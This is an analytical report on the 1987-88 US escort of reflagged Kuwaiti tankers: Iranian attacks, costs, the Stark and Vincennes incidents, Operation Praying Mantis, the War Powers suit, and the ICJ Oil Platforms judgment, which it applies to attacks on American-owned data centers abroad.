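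Iran denied responsibility and blamed Iraq, which had its own version of the missile. American analysts examined wreckage from two of the missiles fired at Kuwait and found a guidance unit and ground-launcher fittings that Iraq's air-launched version did not use. As with the mines, they could establish who was responsible, but only after the attack.

The *Sungari* was American-owned but flew the Liberian flag, while the *Sea Isle City* flew the American flag and belonged to an American company with a Kuwaiti owner. Iran hit both with the same kind of weapon, in nearly the same place, a day apart, so neither American ownership nor an American flag prevented an attack. Washington retaliated only for the *Sea Isle City*, by destroying an Iranian oil platform. The flag was not the only difference, because nobody was hurt on the *Sungari* and Washington may have been less willing to tolerate a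 second attack. Still, registration appears to have mattered more than ownership to the American response.

Richer argues that Iran had little reason to expect retaliation for the *Sea Isle City*. Iran had already fired missiles toward Kuwait in early September, and Kuwait had responded by expelling five Iranian diplomats. The tanker was engaged in trade that Iran considered part of Iraq's war effort, and it was outside American protection. If he is right, the United States had been clearer about the limits of its escorts than about which attacks it would tolerate, and Iran attacked a ship that was outside those limits but that the United States would still retaliate for.

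### Ships and places without an escort

After July, Iran mostly attacked targets the Navy was not guarding. It laid mines where it hoped nobody would see, fired missiles at ships waiting off Kuwait, and sent gunboats and speedboats after ships under other flags. In early October it assembled about 60 speedboats in the northern Gulf and sent them toward a Saudi offshore oil field. According to press reports, Saudi planes and ships turned them back, but Mobley cites a later history that attributes the retreat to rough seas.

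The eleven reflagged tankers mostly carried refined products or liquefied gas. Most of Kuwait's crude oil left on other ships, without American escorts. In December Iran attacked three neutral crude carriers, which reportedly put some of Kuwait's deliveries to Europe and East Asia at risk.

By one count, attacks on ships sailing to or from Kuwait rose from 10 in 1986 to 40 in 1987. By another, 16 of the 1987 attacks came after the first convoy. If the two counts are comparable, 40 percent of the year's attacks came in the 45 percent of the year after the escorts began, so Iran was attacking Kuwait's trade at much the same rate as before.

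Other shipowners wanted protection too. Some British and French commanders quietly let foreign ships join the back of their convoys, which in some cases kept them safe. American crews could offer less help during an attack, but they often helped afterward. In December their helicopters evacuated 11 people from a burning Cypriot tanker and 11 more from a South Korean freighter. In spring 1988 the United States extended its protection to friendly and neutral ships outside declared war zones.

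### What the operation cost and who shared the work

Reflagging itself cost the government almost nothing. GAO's *Additional Costs to Government* (1987), a fact sheet from Congress's audit agency, estimated that the Coast Guard had spent 402 staff-days on the tankers by that autumn. The Coast Guard billed the Kuwaiti shipping company for about $19,000 in inspectors' travel. The Maritime Administration charged $250 to process each contract under which a Kuwaiti company chartered the ships back.

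Protection was much more expensive. The military services estimated that it would cost an extra $69 million from July through September 1987. The Navy's share was $59.8 million, including $25 million to move people and supplies, $20.2 million for ship fuel, and $10.8 million for flying. Most of the fuel went to ships in the Arabian Sea, outside the Gulf, where an aircraft carrier and its escorts stood by to support the convoys.

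These figures are rough. The Navy could not fully separate the cost of protecting the tankers from the cost of its other operations in the region, so $69 million may be too high. But the estimate left out extra ship maintenance, which the Navy thought might be needed later. GAO did not check the services' figures for accuracy or completeness.

The extra cost to the United States had reached about $240 million by January 1990, according to GAO's *Burden Sharing* (1990). That figure includes about $57 million to repair the *Samuel B. Roberts* and is net of a credit of about $155 million for fuel supplied by countries in the region. Without that credit, the extra cost would have been closer to $395 million. Neither amount includes ordinary crew pay, which the United States would have paid anyway.

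The force grew far beyond the three additional warships in the June plan. *Without Clear Objectives* (Selby, 1997), a Naval War College paper by an officer who had served in the Gulf, reported more than thirty warships in the region by the end of 1987, along with patrol boats, special forces and two barges used as floating bases. GAO gave a peak of 18 ships, probably because it counted a smaller area or fewer types of vessel. According to Selby, the Navy needed about seven ships to keep one on patrol, because the others were in training, in transit or under repair. The estimates of extra cost do not reflect this commitment of ships. Two helicopter crashes in the Gulf in 1987 killed five people.

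Britain and Italy turned down American requests for minesweepers after the *Bridgeton* incident. Britain and France changed their minds when mines appeared in the Gulf of Oman, and Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands later sent ships as well. The European navies cleared mines and escorted ships under their own flags. To compare contributions, GAO multiplied the number of days each country's ships spent in the region between October 1987 and August 1988 by American daily operating costs:

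| Country | Share of the naval effort |
|---|---|
| United States | 40% |
| France | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 10% |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | 9% |
| Italy | 7% |

The method weights aircraft carriers heavily, at $74,000 a day, and minesweepers very lightly, at $1,500, although mines had caused the only damage to a convoy. France ranks high largely because it sent a carrier. The Belgian and Dutch share is hard to explain, because at those rates their four minesweepers would have cost at most a twelfth as much as the French carrier alone, which implies a share of less than 3 percent. The method also leaves out the American amphibious ships and every country's support ships, for lack of cost data.

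Countries without ships in the Gulf helped in other ways. West Germany took over some naval duties in the Mediterranean, which freed other ships for the Gulf, and Luxembourg gave $400,000. Japan, which bought more Gulf oil than any other industrial democracy, paid $9 million for a navigation system in the Gulf. It also counted $500 million in loans to Oman and Jordan as part of its contribution, though Jordan is not on the Gulf and at least part of its loan was for farming and roads.

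### Did the escorts reduce attacks?

How well the convoys worked depends on whether the aim was to keep oil flowing, protect the reflagged tankers or make the Gulf safer for all ships.

GAO judged the operation successful in keeping oil flowing because Gulf production rose from about 10 million barrels a day in early 1987 to about 12 million in the third quarter, with no disruption and little change in prices. But the escorts can hardly explain the increase, since the convoys began only in late July and the reflagged ships carried little crude. Oil had also been getting out before the convoys began. The strongest argument that the escorts helped supply is that they may have prevented a worse disruption later, though production figures cannot show this.

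The reflagged tankers suffered two known hits in 1987, one of them under escort. That is a good record in a year when the United Nations listed attacks on 169 ships, six of which sank, but it is less convincing as evidence of deterrence. At the rate of under 1 percent that Armacost gave for all Gulf traffic, 56 unprotected ships would have suffered at most about one hit, the same number as the escorted ships. The tankers probably faced a higher risk than average because Iran was singling out Kuwait's trade, but there is no count of unescorted voyages to Kuwait for a fair comparison. The later record is more persuasive, since there was no further damage and the Navy completed about 127 escort missions in the whole operation.

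Iran had earlier shown restraint toward American merchant ships, but it did not fully extend that restraint to the reflagged tankers, which it still regarded as Kuwaiti. Its prime minister had warned that Kuwait could not help Iraq and expect to be safe under a superpower's flag. Iranian weapons hit two of the tankers within three months of the first convoy.

For shipping in general, the Gulf became more dangerous after the convoys began. The monthly figures for 1987 from the U.S. Naval Institute and Selby's total for 1988 give the following picture:

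| Period | Ships attacked by Iraq | Ships attacked by Iran |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1987 | 33 | 32 |
| July–December 1987 | 55 | 59 |
| January 1988 to the August ceasefire | 38 | 52 |

The escorts were responsible for at most part of the increase in attacks. The first convoys sailed during a lull that they had not caused. It began on July 20 and ended when Iraq resumed its attacks on August 29. Iraq attacked 12 ships in September, up from four in August, and Iran attacked 16, up from five. Iran might have directed some of its attacks at the reflagged tankers if they had sailed alone, in which case the escorts moved the danger to other ships without adding to it. The figures cannot show how many attacks shifted this way.

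The decline in attacks in 1988 cannot be clearly attributed to the escorts either. Iranian attacks fell from almost ten a month in late 1987 to about seven a month before the ceasefire, but Iraqi attacks, which the escorts were not intended to stop, fell further, from about nine a month to five. The United States also destroyed Iranian warships in April 1988 and widened its protection soon afterward, while Iraq was winning on land, so the effect of the convoys cannot be isolated.

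Selby and Richer both conclude that the attacks stopped because the war ended. Selby attributes the ceasefire mainly to Iranian exhaustion. Richer gives more weight to Iraq's recapture of the Faw peninsula, which deprived Iran of its main bargaining chip, but accepts that American attacks on Iran's navy contributed. He adds that nobody can know what would have happened if the United States had stayed out.

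## American retaliation, escalation and the dispute with Congress

In June 1987 Weinberger told Congress that the United States would defend ships under its own flag, not neutral shipping in general. Ten months later his successor, Frank Carlucci, offered help to most of the neutral ships in the Gulf. By then American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms and sunk Iranian warships. In July 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Congress argued about the operation throughout but neither authorized nor ended it.

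### The attack on the *Stark*

The United States first loosened its rules of engagement after an Iraqi attack two months before the first convoy. On May 17, 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the *Stark* while it was patrolling outside Iran's declared war zone. *Better Lucky Than Good* (Kelley 2007), a Navy officer's thesis, reports that the captain, Glenn Brindel, had been warned in two briefings about Iraqi pilots firing on American ships by mistake, and that Bernsen had warned him again in person. Three days before the attack, another American warship had to warn off an Iraqi jet by radio.

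An American radar plane detected the jet more than an hour before the jet fired. The *Stark*'s crew tracked it but did not radio a warning until about the time the pilot launched his second missile, and they never fired back. The officer directing the ship's defenses testified that he had left the radar-guided gun off because he feared it would shoot down the jet, although the jet never came within the gun's range.

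The Navy's inquiry blamed Brindel and his watch team and concluded that the existing rules had allowed them to defend the ship. Commanders changed the rules anyway, under political pressure from Washington. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote to Bernsen: "We can't afford to take a second hit….We shoot first." A day later captains had permission to warn an aircraft at 50 miles and fire on it at 25. Brindel and two of his officers lost their posts. Kelley argues that other captains learned from this never to take the first hit.

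The Iraqi attack, which killed 37 Americans, also affected the escort plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Bars Soviet or Iran Control of Gulf*, the president approved a plan to assemble enough firepower to respond if Iran attacked Gulf traffic despite the American presence. The tougher rules mostly affected Iran. American officers coordinated more closely with Iraq and worked out procedures to prevent another mistake. Washington accepted Iraq's apology and took no further action. Cox (2018), in *No Higher Honor*, an account by the director of the Navy's history office, writes that Saddam Hussein saw this response as weakness.

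### The platform strike of October 1987

The Navy's first clashes with Iran were with crews it had caught during operations. It captured the minelayer *Iran Ajr* in September. The next fight came on October 8, when Iranian speedboats near Farsi Island fired an American-made Stinger missile at Army helicopters and missed. The helicopters sank one boat and badly damaged two others. Nine Iranians died, by Cox's count.

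On October 19, after three days of planning, the United States retaliated for the missile that had hit the *Sea Isle City*. Iran had fired the missile from the Faw peninsula, but the Americans targeted the Reshadat and Resalat oil complexes in the middle of the Gulf. In his report to Congress (cataloged by the Reiss Center on Law and Security), Reagan described the main target as an armed platform with radar that Iran used to stage helicopter and small-boat attacks and to support minelaying.

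The Navy gave the platform's crew 20 minutes to leave before destroyers opened fire. The shells did little damage to the open steel framework. Commandos boarded one platform, collected documents and set explosives. The International Court of Justice's judgment on the strikes, *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), records that the attack destroyed two Reshadat platforms and that both complexes were under repair at the time.

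This was a cautious choice of target that spared the Iranian mainland and probably cost Iran little immediate oil income. It also left Iran able to fire Silkworms from Faw, as it did again the following April. Reagan said there would be no war with Iran because "they're not that stupid."

### The mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts*

For about six months after that, American and Iranian forces avoided shooting at each other. American warships still had no authority to defend other countries' ships, but they began to interfere with Iranian attacks on them. Cox explains that new rules let the warships sail close to a neutral ship to discourage an attack, or maneuver aggressively around an Iranian warship to distract it. The frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* repeatedly got in the way of the *Sabalan*, an Iranian frigate notorious for firing into the crew quarters of merchant ships.

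Cox believes this saved sailors' lives. Kelley thinks it began the United States' move toward deeper involvement in the war, and blames Rear Admiral Anthony Less, by then the American commander in the Gulf. Both may be right. The Navy was already giving some protection to foreign ships well before anyone in Washington announced it.

On April 14, 1988, the *Roberts* was returning from an escort mission when a lookout saw three mines ahead. The captain, Paul Rinn, tried to back out along the ship's wake, but the ship struck another mine. The explosion broke the keel and tore a nine-foot hole in the hull. Ten sailors were injured, but nobody died, partly because Rinn had already ordered everyone he could spare up from below. The crew fought the fires for more than four hours.

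Other mines nearby had no barnacles, so they had not been in the water long. Their markings were of the same type and series as those on the *Iran Ajr*'s mines. Reagan wrote in a letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1988) that there was no doubt Iran had laid them to damage American or other neutral ships, but the World Court later found the evidence inconclusive.

It is less clear which Iranian force laid the minefield. Kelley writes that the Revolutionary Guards laid it against the wishes of Iran's regular navy, which had tried to sweep it. Cox says a cargo ship belonging to the regular navy laid it. If Kelley is right, the United States needed to deter the Guards, but it retaliated by sinking regular navy warships.

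### Operation Praying Mantis

American officials disagreed about how to retaliate. The State Department wanted a proportionate response. General Crist wanted to hit oil platforms that Iran used to watch the convoys, and Less proposed strikes on the naval base at Bandar Abbas. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to sink a warship. Washington chose two platforms, Sassan and Sirri, and Crowe personally told Less to sink the *Sabalan* as well.

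The operation, called Praying Mantis, began on the morning of April 18 with nine ships in three groups and aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise*. After warning the crews to leave, the Americans shelled both platforms, and Marines blew up what remained of Sassan. Iran then fought back:

- The missile boat *Joshan* ignored repeated warnings and fired a Harpoon, an American-made anti-ship missile, at the cruiser *Wainwright*. It narrowly missed. American ships sank the *Joshan*, killing 15 of its crew.
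- Speedboats attacked ships and a rig in an offshore oil field, including an American-flag supply vessel. Carrier aircraft sank at least one of the boats.
- The frigate *Sahand* fired at American planes, which sank it with help from a destroyer. Cox puts the dead at 45 or more, and Kelley says most of the crew of 135 went down with the ship.
- The *Sabalan* came out late in the day and also fired at a plane. A single bomb disabled it.

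More American aircraft could have sunk the damaged *Sabalan*, but Crowe advised Carlucci to stop, saying "we've shed enough blood today". Commanders had already called off an attack on a third platform. The only Americans killed were the two crew members of a Marine helicopter that crashed after dark, with no sign of combat damage.

The American response killed at least 60 Iranians, although the mine had killed nobody. Most died after Iranian ships had opened fire, but the American plan had always included sinking a warship. Reagan told Congress that the United States now considered the matter closed.

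On the same day, Iraq recaptured the Faw peninsula using chemical weapons. Cox thinks the coincidence gave Iran more reason to believe that the United States was now fighting on Iraq's side.

### Help for neutral ships

The battle revived the question of which ships the United States should protect. Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, pointed out that American warships had to stand by if Iran attacked a British or French ship in front of them. He told a television interviewer that protecting only eleven ships from a country allied with Iraq made the United States appear to have taken Iraq's side (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Senator John Warner wanted to protect American-owned ships under foreign flags, particularly those bringing oil to the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Role Countering Iran Boats Seen for Coast Guard*. His proposal would have made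 American ownership a ground for protection, which it had not been when a missile hit the Liberian-flag *Sungari*.

Similar ideas had circulated inside the administration since the summer of 1987, but Weinberger and General Crist had opposed them. Carlucci, who had since replaced Weinberger, was more willing. Crowe proposed the change to him as a way to increase military pressure on Iran.

On April 29 Carlucci announced that American forces would assist friendly, neutral ships under attack if they were outside the declared war zones, carried no contraband and did not resist a lawful search. He said the United States did not want to be the policeman of the Gulf, but "cannot stand by and watch innocent people be killed". In the Los Angeles Times' *Decision Near on Widened U.S. Gulf Role, Shultz Says*, Secretary of State George Shultz had earlier described the issue as whether a Navy ship already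 present should help if a neutral captain asked. The new policy offered less than the convoys to which American-flagged ships were still entitled, but a ship no longer needed an American flag to get help in an emergency.

The new policy formally applied to both Iran and Iraq, but Kelley notes that only Iran was then attacking ships outside the declared zones, so it restrained only Iran. Nunn had worried that the earlier, narrower promise looked partisan, and the broader one favored Iraq even more.

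Kelley also argues that the change was unnecessary, because the original policy had largely met its goals by April and Iranian attacks were already falling. He counts five attacks by the Revolutionary Guards in May and three in June. Iran condemned the change. The speaker of its parliament, Hashemi Rafsanjani, warned that future clashes with the Navy might have repercussions around the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

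### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser *Vincennes* reached the Gulf in late May to fill a gap in radar coverage near the Strait of Hormuz and guard against Silkworm missiles. The Navy had designed the ship's Aegis system, which could track many aircraft at once, for the open ocean. A retired officer complained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission* that putting such a ship into what amounted to a lake made most of its special abilities irrelevant.

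On July 2 the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* answered a distress call from a Danish ship and drove off Iranian speedboats with a warning shot. Kelley identifies this as the first time an American warship helped a foreign one under the new policy. The next morning the *Montgomery* saw more speedboats approaching merchant ships, and Less's command sent the *Vincennes* to assist. The events that followed took less than an hour:

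1. At 9:15 the crew of the *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported gunfire from the speedboats. To come under such close fire, the helicopter must have flown nearer than the four miles that American rules allowed.
2. The captain, Will Rogers, headed toward the boats and asked permission to attack. Less first asked him to check that they were not leaving. On hearing that they were closing in, he agreed, and both ships opened fire at 9:43. During the fight they crossed into Iranian waters.
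3. At 9:47 an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military planes. The *Vincennes*'s crew misidentified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.
4. The *Vincennes* and the frigate *Sides* sent nine radio warnings. The airliner did not answer.
5. At 9:54 Rogers fired two missiles. Both hit, and all 290 people on board died.

Crowe gave the Pentagon's first account, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared what the two men said:

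| Point | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification signal | That of an F-14 | No evidence of a military signal |

In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe discussed how the errors might have happened. One operator had pointed the equipment that reads aircraft identification signals at the airfield and did not adjust it as the airliner flew away, so it may have picked up another plane's military code. The inquiry could not fully explain why four crew members believed the airliner was descending when the ship's own data showed it climbing. A sailor had checked the airline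 schedule but overlooked the flight, which the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes partly to poor light, a time-zone difference and the plane's late departure.

Crowe concluded that none of these errors was decisive. Rogers was in a gunfight, and an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at him and ignoring his warnings. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and he had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe found no culpable conduct and said Iran bore the main responsibility, because its boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into the fighting. The second reason is weak, because Crowe himself thought the airliner's crew had probably not been told of the fighting.

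The Navy did not discipline anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci ordered changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators.

The sharpest criticism came from a fellow Navy officer, David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides*. He wrote in 1989 that other officers called the *Vincennes* "Robo Cruiser" because it behaved aggressively. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quoted his view that restraint was "not her long suit". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, specialists on the *Sides* had correctly identified the airliner's civilian signal. But no one aboard radioed the ship's assessment to Rogers, an omission Kelley calls a critical error.

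Kelley accepts that human error was the direct cause but argues that the decision of April 29 laid the foundation for the disaster by bringing American and Iranian forces into more frequent contact. The decision explains why the *Montgomery* was watching the speedboats but does not fully explain the shooting, which began over an American helicopter that the Navy would also have defended under the original policy. The rules that followed the *Stark* attack also mattered. Brindel had lost his command for failing to act against an approaching aircraft, and Rogers's orders stated that the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack".

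The wider policy continued after the disaster. On July 14 Reagan reported another clash, in which Iranian boats had fired on American helicopters answering a distress call from a Panamanian tanker (Reiss Center on Law and Security, *Report 19880714A*).

### Did American force bring about the ceasefire?

On July 17, 1988, Iran accepted the Security Council's ceasefire resolution, which it had resisted for a year. The ceasefire took effect on August 20. A month later, the White House's *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (1988) announced that the Navy would stop escorting American-flag ships closely but would stay near enough to help if someone threatened them.

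The timing partly supports the view that force worked. The administration had hoped that Praying Mantis and Iraq's victory at Faw would together push Iran toward a settlement, and Iran accepted one three months later. Iran's attacks on shipping also fell after April, from nine a month to fewer than five by Kelley's count.

Iran was also losing the land war. After retaking Faw, Iraq drove Iranian troops out of southern Iraq by late June and entered Iranian territory on July 13 for the first time since 1982. Iran accepted the ceasefire four days later. Those defeats threatened Iran far more directly than the loss of a few ships and could explain its decision even without American pressure. The naval losses probably contributed to the decision by showing that Iran had no good way to improve its position at sea.

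Flight 655 may have influenced the timing of the ceasefire. Kelley argues that it gave Iran's leaders political cover to stop fighting, and Cox also believes it contributed significantly. Iran's president cited the importance of saving lives when he accepted the resolution. If Kelley and Cox are right, one of the strongest American influences on the ceasefire was an accident. If Iran also gave way partly because it thought the United States had joined the war, the policy succeeded partly by convincing Iran that the American claim of neutrality was false.

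Kelley agrees that the United States had achieved its aims by August, but he attributes much of this to luck. If the mine of July 1987 had hit a warship instead of the *Bridgeton*, public reaction might have ended the escorts. If the *Roberts* had sunk, Washington might have bombed the Iranian mainland.

### The War Powers Resolution

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking. In 1973, after the Vietnam War, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. It works in stages:

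- The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities.
- The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
- The president must withdraw them within 60 days after that report was due, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorizes them to stay.

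The law also requires reports on some other deployments, but those reports do not start the 60-day clock. The start of the clock therefore depended on whether the escorts had entered "hostilities". If they had done so when the first convoy sailed on July 22, 1987, the 60 days would have run out around September 22, before either platform strike.

The administration argued that the law did not apply because the United States was neutral and not on the brink of war with Iran. Weinberger's low estimate of the danger to American warships supported this position. But neutrality was a poor answer, since the law applies based on the situation American forces face, regardless of which side their government takes. The argument became harder to sustain with each clash. The Reiss Center, for example, classifies Reagan's report of July 14, 1988, as one that describes actual or imminent hostilities.

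The administration also claimed that the president could act without Congress. In written answers printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The War Power After 200 Years* (1989), Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the president could use force on his own authority to protect ships of American registry from unlawful attack. Reflagging therefore strengthened the president's case for acting alone. But Sofaer said the same authority covered attacks on friendly ships near American forces, so on his view the president could have approved the wider protection of April 1988 without reflagging any ships.

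Reagan sent Congress reports after American military action. He described his letter on Praying Mantis as "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", which avoided conceding that the law required it. Sofaer said the administration took no position on which part of the law the reports came under. Reagan never acknowledged that the law's 60-day clock had started, and doing so might also have put Kuwait's majority stake in Chesapeake Shipping at risk.

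### The suit by 110 House members

On August 7, 1987, Representative Mike Lowry and more than 100 other Democrats sued to make Reagan file the report that would start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. Lowry cited the mining of the *Bridgeton* two weeks earlier as proof that American forces faced imminent hostilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Move to Use War Powers Act Against Gulf Policy*. The plaintiffs later added the attack on the *Iran Ajr* to their case and dropped a separate claim that the reflagging itself was illegal.

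Judge George Revercomb, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, dismissed the case in December 1987 without deciding whether there were hostilities. One of his two reasons was that the plaintiffs' real dispute was with their "fellow legislators". Members had introduced several bills to invoke the law, but Congress had passed none. The Senate had also rejected a bill to authorize the escorts. A ruling either way would have imposed on Congress a position it had not agreed on.

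His second reason was that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. If a court declared that hostilities existed, it would contradict the president and might lead other countries to doubt American neutrality. This reasoning gave the administration considerable freedom, because its claim to be neutral became a reason for courts not to examine whether its forces were fighting.

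Revercomb said a court could step in if the president still refused to report after Congress passed a resolution declaring that hostilities existed. Representative Peter DeFazio, one of the plaintiffs, called this absurd in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Throws Out Democrats' Suit Over War Powers*, because Congress would have to pass a law over a certain veto to enforce one it had already passed. He had a point, since the 1973 law was supposed to make a president seek approval to continue an operation. The operation would therefore end if a divided Congress did nothing, but Revercomb's approach let it continue.

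Congressional opponents had other means, such as refusing to fund the escorts, but those also required majorities they did not have. The administration was therefore able to widen its promise in April 1988 without a vote.

The plaintiffs appealed, but in October 1988 three judges unanimously ruled against them because the ceasefire had made their claims moot, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress* adds that the judges considered the matter a political question. Seven of the eight such suits it covers, from the 1980s to 2011, ended without a ruling on whether the president had broken the law.

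## When an attack on an asset is an attack on the United States

American judges declined to rule on the fighting in the Gulf, but in 2003 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held that the United States could not justify its strikes on Iranian oil platforms as self-defense. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The Court had to decide whether attacks on reflagged, American-owned and naval ships had given the United States that right.

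A data center has no flag, and even if an American company owns it, it is on the host state's territory and subject to that state's law. A missile strike on it is therefore an attack on the host state. Whether it is also an attack on the United States depends on several tests that the Court applied to the tankers.

### A case about a commerce treaty

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1992. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so Iran relied on a Treaty of Amity that the two countries had signed in 1955. One article promised "freedom of commerce and navigation" between their territories, and another permitted measures necessary to protect a party's "essential security interests". The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) records that neither government had mentioned the treaty at the time of the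 strikes.

Iran argued that destroying the platforms had violated its freedom of commerce. The United States denied this, invoked the security exception, and counterclaimed that Iran had violated the same article by attacking ships. William Taft represented the United States as the State Department's legal adviser. In 1987, as deputy secretary of defense, he had requested the safety waivers for the tankers.

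The Court considered the security exception first. It reasoned that the two governments could not have meant it to permit unlawful force, so a military measure was "necessary" only if it met the ordinary rules of self-defense. By 14 votes to 2, the Court found that the strikes did not meet those rules. By the same vote, it found that the strikes had not violated the treaty, so Iran received no compensation. The first platforms were not producing oil when the Americans attacked, because Iraq had already damaged them. By the time of the second strikes, an American embargo had stopped direct imports from Iran. Iranian oil still reached the United States as fuel refined in Europe, but the Court treated this as trade between other parties.

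The American counterclaim failed by 15 votes to 1 because none of the ten ships it listed was trading between Iran and the United States. For example, the *Esso Freeport* was sailing from Saudi Arabia to Louisiana, and the *Texaco Caribbean* was carrying Iranian crude to Rotterdam.

Both sides therefore lost their treaty claims, and the Court's long discussion of self-defense did not change the result. Green's *The Oil Platforms Case* criticized the Court for examining a defense to a violation that it then found had not occurred. It also argued that the Court had exceeded its jurisdiction, since neither side's final submissions had asked for a ruling on self-defense. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the Court was examining the law on force through the "eye of the needle" of a commerce clause. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado,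 2018) defended the Court's interpretation, arguing that the Charter's limits on force override any other treaty.

The defense is persuasive on how to read the exception, but it does not explain why the Court needed to reach the exception at all. The Court never said outright that the United States had violated the Charter, although Bekker (2003), in *The World Court Finds that U.S. Attacks on Iranian Oil Platforms*, and Green both understood it to have found a violation. The judgment bound only the two parties, and in 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving the 1955 treaty. The judgment now matters mainly as a guide to how other governments and lawyers may judge an American claim of self-defense.

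### Proving who fired

The United States had to prove that Iran had fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. It was not enough to show that Iran was a likelier culprit than Iraq. The Court went through the American evidence piece by piece:

- Satellite and aerial pictures showed what the United States said were Iranian missile sites on the Faw peninsula. The Court did not find them clear enough.
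- A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead from the direction of Faw. He gave his statement ten years later and had seen neither the launch nor the impact. The Arabic version did not give the missile's bearing.
- Fragments of other missiles fired at Kuwait that year came from the Silkworm type. The Court called this "suggestive, but no more", because the United States had no fragments of the missile in question.
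- Shipping and defense publications blamed Iran, but the Court did not know what they had relied on.

Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. The United States answered that its radar planes had detected no Iraqi military aircraft over the northern Gulf at the time.

The evidence about the mine that hit the *Samuel B. Roberts* was stronger. Mines nearby had serial numbers that matched those of mines aboard the *Iran Ajr*. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq were laying mines.

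The Court never said how much proof it required. Judges Higgins and Buergenthal criticized this omission, and Green agreed that without a stated standard nobody can tell whether the findings were correct. The omission also makes the judgment hard to use, because a government deciding whether to retaliate knows that matching serial numbers are not enough but can't tell what evidence would be.

An attack on a data center might be easier to prove than one on a ship, because the wreckage falls on land, where investigators can collect it. But the host country controls the site, and may prefer not to identify the attacker if it wants to avoid a confrontation. A patron that expects to respond would therefore benefit from agreeing with the host in advance on access to wreckage and radar records.

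Attacks by armed groups are harder to attribute to a state. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, a critique of the American legal case for the 2026 war with Iran, summarizes the rule from the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment. A state may be responsible for a grave attack by an armed group if it sent the group or was substantially involved in the attack. Arming or supplying the group is not enough. The remains of an Iranian-made drone would therefore show where the weapon came from, but would not prove that Iran had attacked.

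### Flag, ownership and aim

The Court then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for every incident up to October 1987. In paragraph 64 of the judgment, it asked whether the incidents amounted to an armed attack on the United States. It gave a separate reason for discounting each one:

| Incident | American connection | The Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile hit on the *Sea Isle City* | American flag | From more than 100 km away, nobody could have aimed the missile at that particular ship |
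| Mining of the *Texaco Caribbean* | American owner or charterer, Panamanian flag | An attack on a ship without an American flag is not in itself an attack on the United States |
| Mining of the *Bridgeton* | American flag | No proof that the minelayers meant to harm it or other American ships |
| Minelaying by the *Iran Ajr* | Waters that American ships used | No evidence that Iran was aiming specifically at the United States |
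| Shots at helicopters on October 8 | American armed forces | No persuasive evidence that Iranian boats or the platform had fired |

The Court called the *Texaco Caribbean* American-owned in one passage and American-chartered in another, while Iran said its owner was Panamanian. These differences did not affect the reasoning, because the Court said its conclusion held "whatever its ownership". American ownership alone was not enough, but the words "in itself" leave some room for it to count alongside other evidence, for instance that the attacker chose ships because of their American owners.

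Even an American flag might not make an attack on a ship an attack on the United States. The *Sea Isle City* and the *Bridgeton* both flew one, yet the Court still asked whether the attacker had intended to hit American ships. Reflagging removed the objection that defeated the claim about the *Texaco Caribbean*, but did not guarantee a right to respond with force.

The Court's emphasis on aim is open to criticism. A state that mines a channel used by American convoys can deny targeting any particular ship. If that denial is enough, a state can weaken its victim's claim of self-defense by using less discriminating weapons. The Court left the flag state with less legal protection against mines than against missiles aimed at a known ship, though it did not say that such mining was lawful.

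If American ownership did not turn an attack on a ship at anchor into an attack on the United States, it is even less likely to do so for a data center on another country's soil. The UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression supports this conclusion. Its examples of aggression include bombarding another state's territory and attacking its armed forces or its "marine and air fleets". Bombing a data center fits the first example, with the host country as the victim. The list does not mention private property abroad, though it is not exhaustive.

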